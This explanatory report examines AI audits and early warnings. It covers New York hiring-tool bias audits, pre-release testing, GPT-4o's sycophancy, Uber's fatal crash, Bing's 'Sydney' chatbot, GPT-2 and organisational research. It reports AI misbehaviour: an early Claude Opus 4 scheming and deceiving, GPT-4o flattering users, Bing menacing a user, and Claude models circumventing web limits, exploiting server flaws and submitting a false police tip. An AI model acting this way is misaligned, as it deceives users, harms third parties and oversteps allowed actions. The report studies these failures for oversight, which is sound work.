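Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates the share of each group's applicants that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most selected group to get the impact ratio. If an airline's tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women for interview, the ratio for women is 0.7. US regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the New York law sets no minimum.

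For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the disclosures required by New York City's Local Law 144. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. The law covers only tools that largely determine a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer without a published audit has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is breaking it.

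The audits that did appear were mostly favourable. In an early set of 13 reports, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected 116 audits for *Auditing the Audits* (2025) and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because one audit can contain dozens of ratios. Some employers therefore published results that could embarrass them, although a low ratio doesn't prove that a tool discriminates.

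Enforcement was weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's article, summarises a December 2025 report by the New York State Comptroller. The city department responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

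The comparison shows that two sets of examiners can reach very different conclusions from the same documents. According to DLA Piper, the department had neither used its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office. The 17 problems concerned compliance with the audit law, so we can't infer from them how many applicants lost a job because of a biased tool.

### What determines what an auditor can find

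The law required the New York auditors to examine sex, race and ethnicity, and nearly all of them examined nothing else. An auditor could comply fully without noticing that a tool rejected applicants because of a disability or their age. The law also treats each tool separately, although an applicant may face several tools and a human interviewer.

Auditors can miss even the problems they are looking for because of the data they use. About 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used test data instead of records of real applicants. Some auditors had generated applicants' scores at random, so their results couldn't show how the tool treats people. Auditors could also legally combine data from several employers. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to include results from the same underlying analyses, so a JetBlue applicant couldn't tell how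 much of the data came from JetBlue.

Missing data was an even more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and the auditors had left those people out of the calculation. If a tool selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and x applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

lowest rate = s / (n + x)

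highest rate = (s + x) / (n + x)

If the airline's tool selects 50% of men and 40 of 100 women, its impact ratio is 0.8. But another 50 applicants might not have stated their sex. If they were all women whom the tool rejected, the rate for women would be 40/150 and the ratio would be 0.53. If they were all women whom it selected, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios they could check in this way might be below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others.

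Auditors with good data still have to decide what to count. At Emory Healthcare in Georgia, the second sepsis model had an AUC of 0.90 when Wong, Currey and colleagues judged it once per hospital visit, and 0.76 when they judged every 15-minute score separately. The first figure suits a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch, while the second is more relevant to a nurse deciding whether to respond to the latest alert.

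Access limits what auditors can investigate. The Michigan researchers could compare the model's scores with patients' records because their own hospital held both. Most New York employers lease their tools, and *Null Compliance* notes that neither they nor their auditors typically have access to the vendor's training data. The team that failed in the hidden-objective experiment also had no access to the model's training data.

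The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to undergo independent audits every year and give the auditors access to their internal systems. But Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025), in *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?*, point out that researchers developed most, if not all, published auditing methods for outsiders without such access. The new auditors may have to work out for themselves how to use their access.

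Payment can affect both what auditors conclude and what the public sees. The New York law requires auditors to have no financial stake in the employer, but the employer still hires them. One auditor declared whether each tool had "passed", and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The auditor may have been lenient, or clients with bad results may have kept them private. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that a lawyer might advise an employer not to publish an audit that shows bias, because it could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. The fine for ignoring the law is at most $1,500 per violation per day, and a discrimination case could cost far more.

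These cases are not enough to calculate a success rate for auditors. Measuring their validity would require the unpublished audits as well as the published ones, and measuring their thoroughness would require a list of what later went wrong with each product. No such list exists for New York's hiring tools. The follow-up of the sepsis model is unusually good, but it covers only one product, and researchers may be more likely to publish an audit that contradicts a developer's claims than one that confirms them.

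### Testing AI models before release

Some AI companies let outsiders test a general-purpose model before releasing it. The system card for Claude Opus 4, a report Anthropic published with the model in May 2025, describes tests of an early version by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models. Apollo advised against releasing that version because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic wrote that its own staff had seen much the same behaviour, and it released a later version in which it believed it had largely fixed the cause. Apollo's warning can't count as a hit or a false alarm because the public never used the version Apollo tested.

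Early access doesn't guarantee that outside testers will find a flaw before release. In September 2025 OpenAI described its work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation on ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. The centre had early access, but its testers found two new security flaws only when they examined the released product. An attacker could have used them to take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI had also missed the flaws, and fixed them within one business day of the centre's report.

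Outside testers also can't examine changes that a company makes after testing ends, such as the updates that made Claude Code worse in 2026. They would have needed continuing access to catch that decline, and even then they might have missed it, as Anthropic's own tests did.

### Members of the public as auditors

Governments use AI to allocate housing, detect fraud and monitor students, and the people affected may know about risks that a professional auditor would overlook. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 people recruited online to assess descriptions of 13 such systems. Each person read about up to three systems, rated how risky a mistake would be and picked the groups each system might harm from a list. They had to predict harm without trying the systems, unlike the users who audited a comment filter or an image search.

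The researchers had listed the groups they expected each system to put at risk. Participants named at least one of these groups 81.5% of the time, but on average they identified only about 52% of the groups listed. Everyone named an expected group for the systems that distributed vaccines and housing, compared with 30% for one that evaluated educational content. Participants usually recognised risks related to race or national origin, but they identified age as relevant in only 43% of the cases where the researchers had expected it, and parental status in 29%.

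The 52% measures how far participants agreed with four researchers, not how well they predicted real failures. Participants also named groups that the researchers had not listed for any system, such as veterans and transgender people. The study counts these as false positives, though some might prove correct if a government used the system. Participants' risk ratings rose only slightly with the researchers' severity ratings. From the lowest to the highest severity on a five-point scale, the average risk rating would rise by about half a point.

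The participants may also have had little local knowledge to contribute, since they were paid online workers, not residents who depended on the systems. Everyone first saw a worked example in which a social worker was concerned about housing and jobs, which could have drawn their attention to poverty and race. Jackson and colleagues did not give the same task to professional auditors, who might have disagreed with the researchers' list as often as the participants did.

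## Documented warnings before AI failures

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' study predicted harm from written descriptions. In a few well-known cases, someone who had tested, managed or used a real AI system raised a concern before the system failed in public. Journalists or the company later published the warning, so outsiders can compare it with what happened.

### Testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off

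On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them even when it shouldn't have. According to user reports collected in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), it praised an absurd business idea, supported one user's decision to stop taking medication and told another that they were a messenger from God. OpenAI finished the release the next day, a Friday, and by Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

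According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had run automated tests on the update, and experts on its staff had talked to the model to catch problems that such tests miss. OpenAI then tried the update on a small group of users in an A/B test, which compares people's ratings and behaviour across two versions of a product. The automated tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the new version, but some of the experts said that the model "felt" slightly off.

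The testers' warning that the model seemed "slightly off" would have fit almost any fault in its manner, including coldness or too many jokes. By OpenAI's account, the testers did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. They noticed a symptom, but nobody could have deduced from their comments that the model would encourage someone to stop taking medication.

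Other OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models prohibited it. But none of OpenAI's release tests measured it. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version too eager to validate users, and that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's account and the Times's could both be true if this discussion never entered the formal review. If the Times is right, though, the warning was more specific than OpenAI described.

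User feedback misled OpenAI twice, first in training and then in the A/B test. The company added a reward to the training based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A model trained to get good ratings from users will probably do well when similar users rate it, so the A/B test was not an independent check on the training.

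Users' complaints after the release were correct and arrived within days. They may have been more informative than ratings because a thumbs-up records only whether someone liked an answer, while a person who complains has usually thought about whether the answer was any good. Georgetown Law quotes OpenAI's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The high ratings and the complaints may also have come from different people. If 2% of ChatGPT's users are appalled and the rest are pleased, the average rating stays high even though millions of people are appalled.

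OpenAI released the update because the trial users liked it. It has not said who approved the release, which Georgetown Law lists among its open questions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a comment on OpenAI's post of the same name, Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was overruling the expert testers on the basis of automated tests and A/B tests. OpenAI agreed that it had made the wrong call, and said that testers' concerns could in future block a release even when the test results are good. The value of this rule depends on how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but it did not report what the testers had said about the others.

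### An email five days before Uber's fatal crash

Robbie Miller, an operations manager in the group that tested Uber's self-driving cars, gave a more detailed warning. On 13 March 2018 he sent an 890-word email to the head of the division and other executives and lawyers, according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018). He wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage". *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (SiliconANGLE, 2018) reports that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February.

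Miller criticised both the software and the backup drivers, who sat behind the wheel ready to take over. He thought Uber had not properly trained or vetted some of them. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) adds that he proposed putting a second person back in each car.

Five days after Miller's email, one of Uber's self-driving cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The backup driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone, according to Cycling Weekly's *Uber warned of self-driving car dangers days before cyclist's death*. Uber stopped its tests, and Miller left the company that month. The public learned of his email only in December, when the news site The Information published it after checking his claims with current and former employees.

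Miller foresaw that the programme was likely to have a serious accident and identified some of the reasons, but he did not predict how the software would fail. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people who cross a road away from a crosswalk. Press accounts of Miller's email don't mention this flaw. The board also blamed the driver's inattention and Uber's poor supervision of its drivers, both similar to Miller's complaints.

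Miller's position as an operations manager probably helped him see the risk. A backup driver knows mainly about their own accidents, and an engineer may treat each accident as a separate fault to repair, but an operations manager can see that the whole fleet is having too many. His warning began with detection, since he inferred the risk of a serious accident from minor ones that had already happened.

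It is unclear what the executives did with the email before the crash. The five days between the two were enough time to take the cars off the road, but not to retrain the drivers. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put two employees in each car. A second employee in the Tempe car might have been watching the road, but nobody can know whether that person would have prevented the crash.

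### A forum complaint about Bing's chatbot

On 23 November 2022, a user in India posted a complaint on Microsoft's support forum titled "this AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving". Microsoft was testing a chatbot called Sydney in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot became rude after the user told it that a humanoid robot called Sophia was better. When the user threatened to report it, the chatbot replied, "No one will listen to you or believe you," according to The Decoder.

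Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023, 76 days after the post. Within about a week, users and journalists were publishing similar conversations. In the most famous, the chatbot told New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic then found the old complaint. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* describes how it spread. Microsoft limited the length of conversations because the chatbot tended to go wrong in long ones.

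This warning was the most precise because the user had copied out the chatbot's replies. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, observed that the replies showed all the same misbehaviour that other people encountered in February. The user was detecting a failure, since the chatbot had already insulted them, but their report was an early warning for anyone deciding whether to release the product to millions of people.

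The complaint did not show how common the behaviour was, and the user had no way to find out. Microsoft could have estimated the rate from its own records of the trial.

Microsoft seems to have known about the problem anyway. The Star (2023) reports that the company had spent months adjusting its models to fix such aggressive replies. In a statement quoted by Digital Trends, Microsoft described Sydney as an old code name for a feature based on earlier models, and said that lessons from testing them had informed its later work. Neither account establishes whether anyone responsible for the chatbot read this post. The company may have missed the warning, or it may have read it, tried to fix the behaviour and wrongly believed that it had succeeded. Better reporting channels would correct only the first of these mistakes.

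### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In the fourth case, nobody is known to have given a warning, and the developer took more than two months to notice the failure. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of action that its Claude models had taken on real websites. The models had exploited software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted sensitive forms, obtained data without the required token or fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

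One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a site about unsolved murders. Claude wrote that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the page did not describe a suspect. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic had instructed Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

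The developers expected a model on the open web to do harm, and these instructions list several ways they thought it might happen. The list doesn't include false tips. A police officer would probably have thought of those immediately, but the developers had no obvious reason to consult one about a test that chose its websites at random.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to the police account in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes a note in which Anthropic says it shared the finding on 8 October, as soon as it had finished a technical review. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". By the police's dates, Anthropic detected the failure 72 days after the tip was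 sent and told them nine days later.

The delay in detection came largely from the order in which Anthropic searched. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, explains that in July the company began reviewing transcripts, the records of what its models had done, starting with cybersecurity tests in which the models were not supposed to have internet access. It then widened the review to other tests, but still searched for severe incidents before milder ones. This order was sensible if the aim was to find the most dangerous behaviour quickly, but it left an incident involving a few polite sentences on a web form until near the end of the review.

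A developer with a very large number of transcripts can hold a complete record of a failure and still not know about it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an early scan of about 141,000 transcripts that missed some tests with internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter selected 9.2 million of these, and Claude read them for signs of serious hacking.

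The police had the tip, but they were no better placed to detect the failure. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip from Anthropic, then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. The spam label protected the investigation, but it also meant that no detective wasted time on the tip and complained. Even a detective who read it would have had little reason to suspect that an AI model had submitted it. An outsider did better in another case, in which the operator of a link-shortening service contacted Anthropic.

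Anthropic turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations and built a tool to block such actions. In testing, the tool stopped all the cases in the report. This is weak evidence that it will stop new ones, because the developers already knew what those cases looked like. The report doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of tests in which they occurred, so outsiders can't tell how rare the behaviour was.

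### A warning that largely did not come true

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. At first it released only a version less than a tenth of that size, because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

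When OpenAI released the final version of GPT-2, it wrote that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it had found some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing. OpenAI's research partners had found that people considered the model's writing fairly credible and that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. This research showed that misuse was possible, but it did not confirm OpenAI's prediction that misuse was likely enough to justify holding the model back.

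OpenAI's caution in releasing GPT-2 is probably not the main reason the harm it warned about was not observed, though acting on a warning can prevent harm. Two computer scientists published their own copy of the full model in August 2019, and anyone could download the original from November, yet no wave of GPT-2 propaganda followed. Some misuse may have gone unnoticed, since readers can't easily tell whether a person or a model wrote a spam message, and OpenAI acknowledged it could not be aware of every threat.

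OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 looks more accurate if it applied to language models in general. People later used more capable models for scams and propaganda, and malicious use was common among the incidents that Rao and colleagues classified. A strict scorer would count the warning as a false alarm about GPT-2, while a generous one would count it as a correct prediction made several years early. OpenAI gave neither a probability nor a deadline, so we can't tell from its announcement which score is fairer.

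### Why these cases can't rank the groups

Knowing the outcome changes how people read a warning. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff had people read about events such as a little-known war of 1814 and estimate how likely each possible outcome had been. When he told people which outcome had occurred, they rated it more likely, even if he asked them to answer as if they did not know. Knowing the outcome also affected which facts they considered relevant. In the same way, the warning "slightly off" now reads like a remark about sycophancy, although in April 2025 it could have meant many things.

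A researcher could reduce this problem by removing the names and dates from Miller's email, mixing it with other internal complaints, and asking people who don't know about the crash which complaints should have stopped the tests. If they picked Miller's email no more often than the others, the executives' failure to act would be easier to understand. None of these warnings appears to have been tested this way.

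Selection bias is harder to correct. Reporters looked for earlier warnings about Uber and Bing because something had gone wrong. If Uber's car had not killed Herzberg, Miller's email would probably still be private. Other managers may have sent equally alarming emails about projects that never hurt anyone. The GPT-2 warning is an exception because OpenAI published it at the time, which companies rarely do.

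Suppose an airline releases 40 updates to its chatbot and four go badly wrong. A journalist investigates those four and finds that testers had objected to three. Whether this shows foresight depends on how often testers also objected to the other 36 updates, which the journalist had no reason to investigate.

| Updates that testers objected to | Failure rate after an objection | Failure rate without one |
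|---|---|---|
| 5 of 40 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 1 of 35 (3%) |
| 30 of 40 | 3 of 30 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |

The airline should listen to the testers in the top row, who are excellent judges. It learns nothing from an objection in the bottom row, because updates fail equally often without one. The journalist would write the same article about three ignored warnings in both cases. The testers' thoroughness is also 0.75 in both, so the airline can determine their validity only by counting the objections that were not followed by a failure.

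Comparisons between groups have the same problem. The warnings about GPT-4o and Uber came from employees, and the one about Bing came from a user. Auditors and red teamers may also have warned about these systems, but their reports often stay confidential. Microsoft's forum has since closed, and Willison notes that only an archived copy of the Bing complaint remains. Without that copy, there would be less evidence of the user's foresight but just as much of Microsoft's.

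Even a complete set of warnings about these systems would cover only a few products, each with different people and risks. The cases can show that a type of mistake is possible, such as users highly rating a model that other users soon complain about, but not how common it is.

| Case | Who warned, and when | How precisely | Channel | Who decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Some of OpenAI's expert testers, before the release of 24 April 2025 | Vague: the model "felt" slightly off | Internal review | OpenAI, which has not named the person who approved the release | OpenAI released the update and began withdrawing it four days later |
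| Uber | Robbie Miller, an operations manager, on 13 March 2018 | Fairly precise about accidents and drivers, but apparently not about the flaw in detecting pedestrians | Email to executives and lawyers | Uber's executives | A car killed Elaine Herzberg five days later, and Uber stopped its tests |
| Bing | A user in India, on 23 November 2022 | Very precise about the behaviour, but not its frequency | Public support forum | Microsoft | Microsoft launched the chatbot 76 days later, then limited the length of conversations |
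| False police tip | No known warning; Anthropic found the tip on 28 September 2026 | Anthropic's instructions banned several risky actions, but not submitting forms | Review of transcripts | Anthropic | The police learned of the tip 81 days after Claude sent it, and Anthropic cut off internet access in internal evaluations |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI, in February 2019 | Named several kinds of misuse, without probabilities or dates | Public announcement | OpenAI | OpenAI released the model in stages and reported no strong evidence of misuse by November 2019 |

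## Research on how warnings travel inside organizations

The executives who received Miller's email had a chance to act on it. Many warnings never reach executives, because the people with the relevant information don't recognise its importance or don't dare to pass it on. Few researchers have studied this inside AI companies, so most of the evidence comes from factories, conventional software projects and hospitals.

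### Information that nobody recognised as a warning

In *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, von Hippel and Tyre (1995) studied circuit-board machines that had 27 problems after they entered use. Users or developers had known about five of these before installation, but the other 22 surprised both groups. For each surprise, von Hippel and Tyre identified the information the engineers would have needed to prevent it, and where that information was during design.

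| Where the information was during design | Surprises |
|---|---|
| Designers had it but did not use it | 10 |
| It existed in the factory, but designers did not know it | 5 |
| It did not exist yet | 7 |

One machine used a camera to find metal patterns on each circuit board, and it sometimes failed on light yellow boards. The developers had tested it on sample boards from the factory, which were all green. Factory staff knew the colours varied but didn't know this would interest the developers. In another case, the designers knew the factory put dots of solder paste under each component. Using solder in the laboratory would have meant complying with costly rules on hazardous materials, so they tested with adhesive tape instead. In the factory, the dots were firm enough to push components sideways.

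A circuit board has many properties, including colour, weight and flexibility. Colour became important only when the engineers chose a camera and lighting that could not pick out the pattern on a yellow board. Even if the factory had sent a complete description of its boards beforehand, the engineers would have had no reason to notice the line about colour.

Later changes caused the remaining seven surprises. For example, engineers working on another part of the process made the boards' plastic coating thinner, and a laser that measured the solder began to reflect off layers of metal underneath. Similarly, an airline employee who rewrites a web page about refunds may not know that the chatbot quotes it.

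Factory staff were the first to notice all 22 problems, usually within a month of installation if the cause had been there from the start, but the problems had surprised them too. The researchers already knew the causes when they looked for the missing facts, so we can't conclude that better communication could have prevented 15 of the 22 surprises.

### Why people keep bad news to themselves

Someone who recognises a problem may still decide not to report it. Researchers who study software projects call this the mum effect. They often investigate it with role-play, in which participants imagine working on a troubled project and say how willing they would be to report the trouble.

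Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001), in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, tested a model in which people first judge whether anyone ought to report bad news, and then whether it is their own responsibility to do so. The model explained only 24% of the variation in participants' willingness to report.

Petter, Randolph and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment almost exactly in *The Trouble with Troubled Projects*. As in the original study, people who thought that someone should report the news felt more responsible for doing so, at least inside the organisation. But those who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell someone in their own chain of command, the opposite of the original result. So a company can't assume that telling engineers safety is everyone's responsibility will make them report more to their managers.

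*Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting* (Park, Im and Keil, 2008) found that people could be more willing to report a problem when an outside supplier was at fault, provided the supplier could not hide it completely. An airline's engineers might then report a flaw in the language model they bought more readily than one in the instructions they wrote. *Organizational silence and whistle-blowing on IT projects*, another role-play experiment, found that company structures, managers' behaviour and demographic differences between employees and top managers all contributed to a climate of silence, which made people less willing to report problems.

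Participants in these experiments were not risking their jobs, so they may have claimed more courage than they would show at work. Surveys of real employees avoid this problem, though they also rely on self-reports. Psychologists who conduct these surveys distinguish voice (raising ideas or concerns) from silence (withholding them).

*Distinguishing voice and silence at work*, a meta-analysis, found an average correlation of only about −0.15 between speaking up (voice) and withholding concerns (silence), which means the two measures share about 2% of their variation. An engineer who raises ten concerns in a meeting may therefore still withhold another. Voice was more closely related to whether people thought speaking up would have an effect, and silence to whether they felt safe. A company that protects its staff from punishment but ignores what they tell it addresses safety but still gives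 them little reason to think speaking up will have an effect.

Burnout may also keep people from reporting problems. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* combined 84 studies of 34,975 people and found a correlation of 0.36 between burnout and staying silent or speaking up less, which means the two share about 13% of their variation. The correlation could also arise because keeping quiet wears people down. None of this research shows how often the withheld warnings were correct.

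### What hospital reports miss

Hospitals are one of the few places where researchers can compare warnings with a separate record of what went wrong. Reviewers can search patients' records for adverse events, which are injuries caused by medical care, and check whether anyone reported them.

*To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* compared a review of patient records with incident reports by staff, complaints by patients and legal claims. The reviewers identified 441 patients with at least one adverse event. Staff or patients had filed reports about 348 patients, but only 16 of them were among the 441, so about 96% of the patients with an adverse event had no report. Staff had reported 2% of the adverse events that the reviewers found.

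Most of the reports concerned patients for whom the reviewers had found no adverse event, but that doesn't make the reports false alarms. Staff and patients thought these situations were important enough to report, and a rude doctor or a confusing explanation may not appear in a patient's record. A company that treated its chatbot's transcripts as a complete record of failures would make a similar mistake, because a transcript doesn't show what the customer did next.

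The methods also find different kinds of problem. In *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals*, problems with diagnosis or assessment made up 0.8% of staff's incident reports but 16% of the problems found in the records of patients who had died. For procedures and treatment, the figures were 7.7% and 40%. Some of this difference must come from comparing patients who died with patients in general. Staff may also find it easier to report a fall than a colleague's wrong diagnosis.

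### Red teams with little time or rank

At AI companies, even people whose job is to deliver bad news can find it hard. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming for generative AI or worked closely with it. Eleven described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described it starting just before release. At that stage, a serious finding can mean expensive rework and a missed launch date.

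One red teamer recalled a boss hinting on the fifth day of testing that they should let the blue team, the system's defenders, win. Another red team broke into the system behind a weather-prediction product and found that they could pause the sensors. Managers ordered the team to stop its attacks, even though the defenders could not fix the flaw. These red teamers had found real weaknesses, and their managers seem to have treated the findings as a threat to the schedule.

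Other teams had too narrow a task to find much. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would use them. Such a test can't detect false advice that contains none of those terms. An engineer at an online retailer said that her company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry on AI safety, because regulators would probably go after the worst.

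Red teamers also tended to be junior. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Most companies gave red teamers no formal psychological support, even when they spent their days labelling violent or pornographic material. If burnout does make people quieter, companies could miss some of the warnings they hired red teamers to give.

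Ren and colleagues recommend involving red teams throughout development. Starting earlier would make repairs cheaper, but one person they interviewed said that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model look for flaws in predictable places and become less creative. A company might need some testers who work with the developers from the start and others who have never met them.

The interviews show what can go wrong but not how often, because the researchers recruited partly through participants' own contacts and several participants worked at universities. They also heard mainly the red teamers' side, and managers might have had good reasons to consider some of the attacks unrealistic.

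### Whose complaints get a hearing

An employee often has to argue for users' warnings. Deng, Guo and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies who had asked users to look for harmful behaviour in AI products (*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, 2023). Five did so partly to collect quotations that would persuade their colleagues. One said that business owners took users' bad experiences more seriously than a data scientist's graphs.

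Stories didn't always work, however. All 12 practitioners said they needed clear numbers to convince managers and other teams. When one of them could offer only "a complex story" instead of the percentage of users affected, a product manager called the work distracting and counterproductive. The same practitioner said data scientists wanted large-scale evidence before approving research with a new group of users, but the company had none because it had never thought of those people as users.

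Status also affected which complaints the companies dealt with. One practitioner said if researchers at a major institute and one user from a community college both raised concerns, the business team would have to put the researchers first, because "it's all about yelling power". Eight of the 12 practitioners said companies favour some groups of users over others. An airline that did this would probably respond quickly to its frequent flyers and might never hear about the wheelchair batteries.

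The practitioners also disagreed with the usual crowdsourcing practice of discarding the worker who contradicts everyone else. If 38 people find a sentence harmless and the 39th finds it offensive, the 39th may be the only one who knows what it means to the people it describes. That person may also be mistaken, so someone has to read their explanation.

These practitioners were unusually committed to involving users, and three of them did it on their own initiative. Elsewhere, there may be no one to argue for users' complaints. Six practitioners also mentioned fear of bad publicity, which gives a company a reason not to ask users to look for failures.

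### Finding the right channel

Outside researchers have less reason to fear a company's managers, but they have to know where to send a report, and many of those whom Longpre and colleagues consulted didn't know. Of the three reporting systems that allowed anonymity, only Anthropic's belonged to an AI company. The others belonged to CERT, which coordinates responses to security flaws, and the AI Incident Database.

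Researchers wanted short forms for reporting flaws, while the people who receive the reports wanted details. To repair a flaw, a developer may need to know the model's exact version and whether the person used it through a website or another company's product, but most forms had a field only for the model's name. FLARE-AI is meant to suit both groups. Users answer a few questions first and then see only the fields that apply. It has six required fields and can send one report to several organisations.

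Most ordinary users will never see such a form. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers with a product problem had reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency. Airline passengers would likewise complain about a chatbot to the airline, not to the company that trained the chatbot's model. If the fault is in the model, fifty businesses may each receive two complaints, and none may see a pattern.

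### Remedies inside the company

Organizations can keep warnings from getting lost by naming a person who must answer each one. There appears to be no controlled test of this at an AI company. Research on employee voice, which studies when workers raise concerns, gives some reason to expect it to help, because people speak up more when they think it will have an effect, and a reply is evidence that someone read the warning. But the named person can't act on a warning without authority over the product.

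A company can also give someone the authority to delay a release, as OpenAI did for its expert testers' concerns after the sycophantic update. Let v be the share of such warnings that are correct, H the cost of the failure and C the cost of the delay. If a delay would allow the developers to prevent the failure, it is worthwhile on average when:

v × H > C

If a week's delay costs the airline $100,000 and a bad update costs it $500,000, the airline should delay when more than 20% of the warnings are correct. It should listen to testers whose objections are right 60% of the time, but not to those who are right 10% of the time. If a bad update could cost $5 million, an objection from the less accurate testers would also justify a delay.

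Since 1975, NASA has collected confidential reports from US aviation workers through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. By 2023 the system had received more than two million reports, including information unavailable from other sources. Wei and Heim attribute its success partly to NASA having no power over airlines and partly to the regulator involving the industry in the design.

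The US railway regulator copied this system with much less success. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined its version, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. AI companies may have even less reason to join, since they compete intensely and are reluctant to share information about their models.

Full anonymity has a drawback too, because nobody can ask the reporter a follow-up question. This is a serious problem when a language model gives a wrong answer only occasionally and the developer needs to reproduce it. A confidential system, in which the recipient knows who sent the report but doesn't tell anyone else, avoids this if people trust the recipient.

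### Whistleblower protection and duties to report

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (those trained with the most computing power) to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

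The law also forbids retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. The largest developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel and send anyone who uses it a monthly update, which comes close to requiring an answer to every warning. The protection would not normally cover a support worker who notices a dangerous pattern in complaints, and an airline's wrong refund rule is far too minor to count as a critical safety incident.

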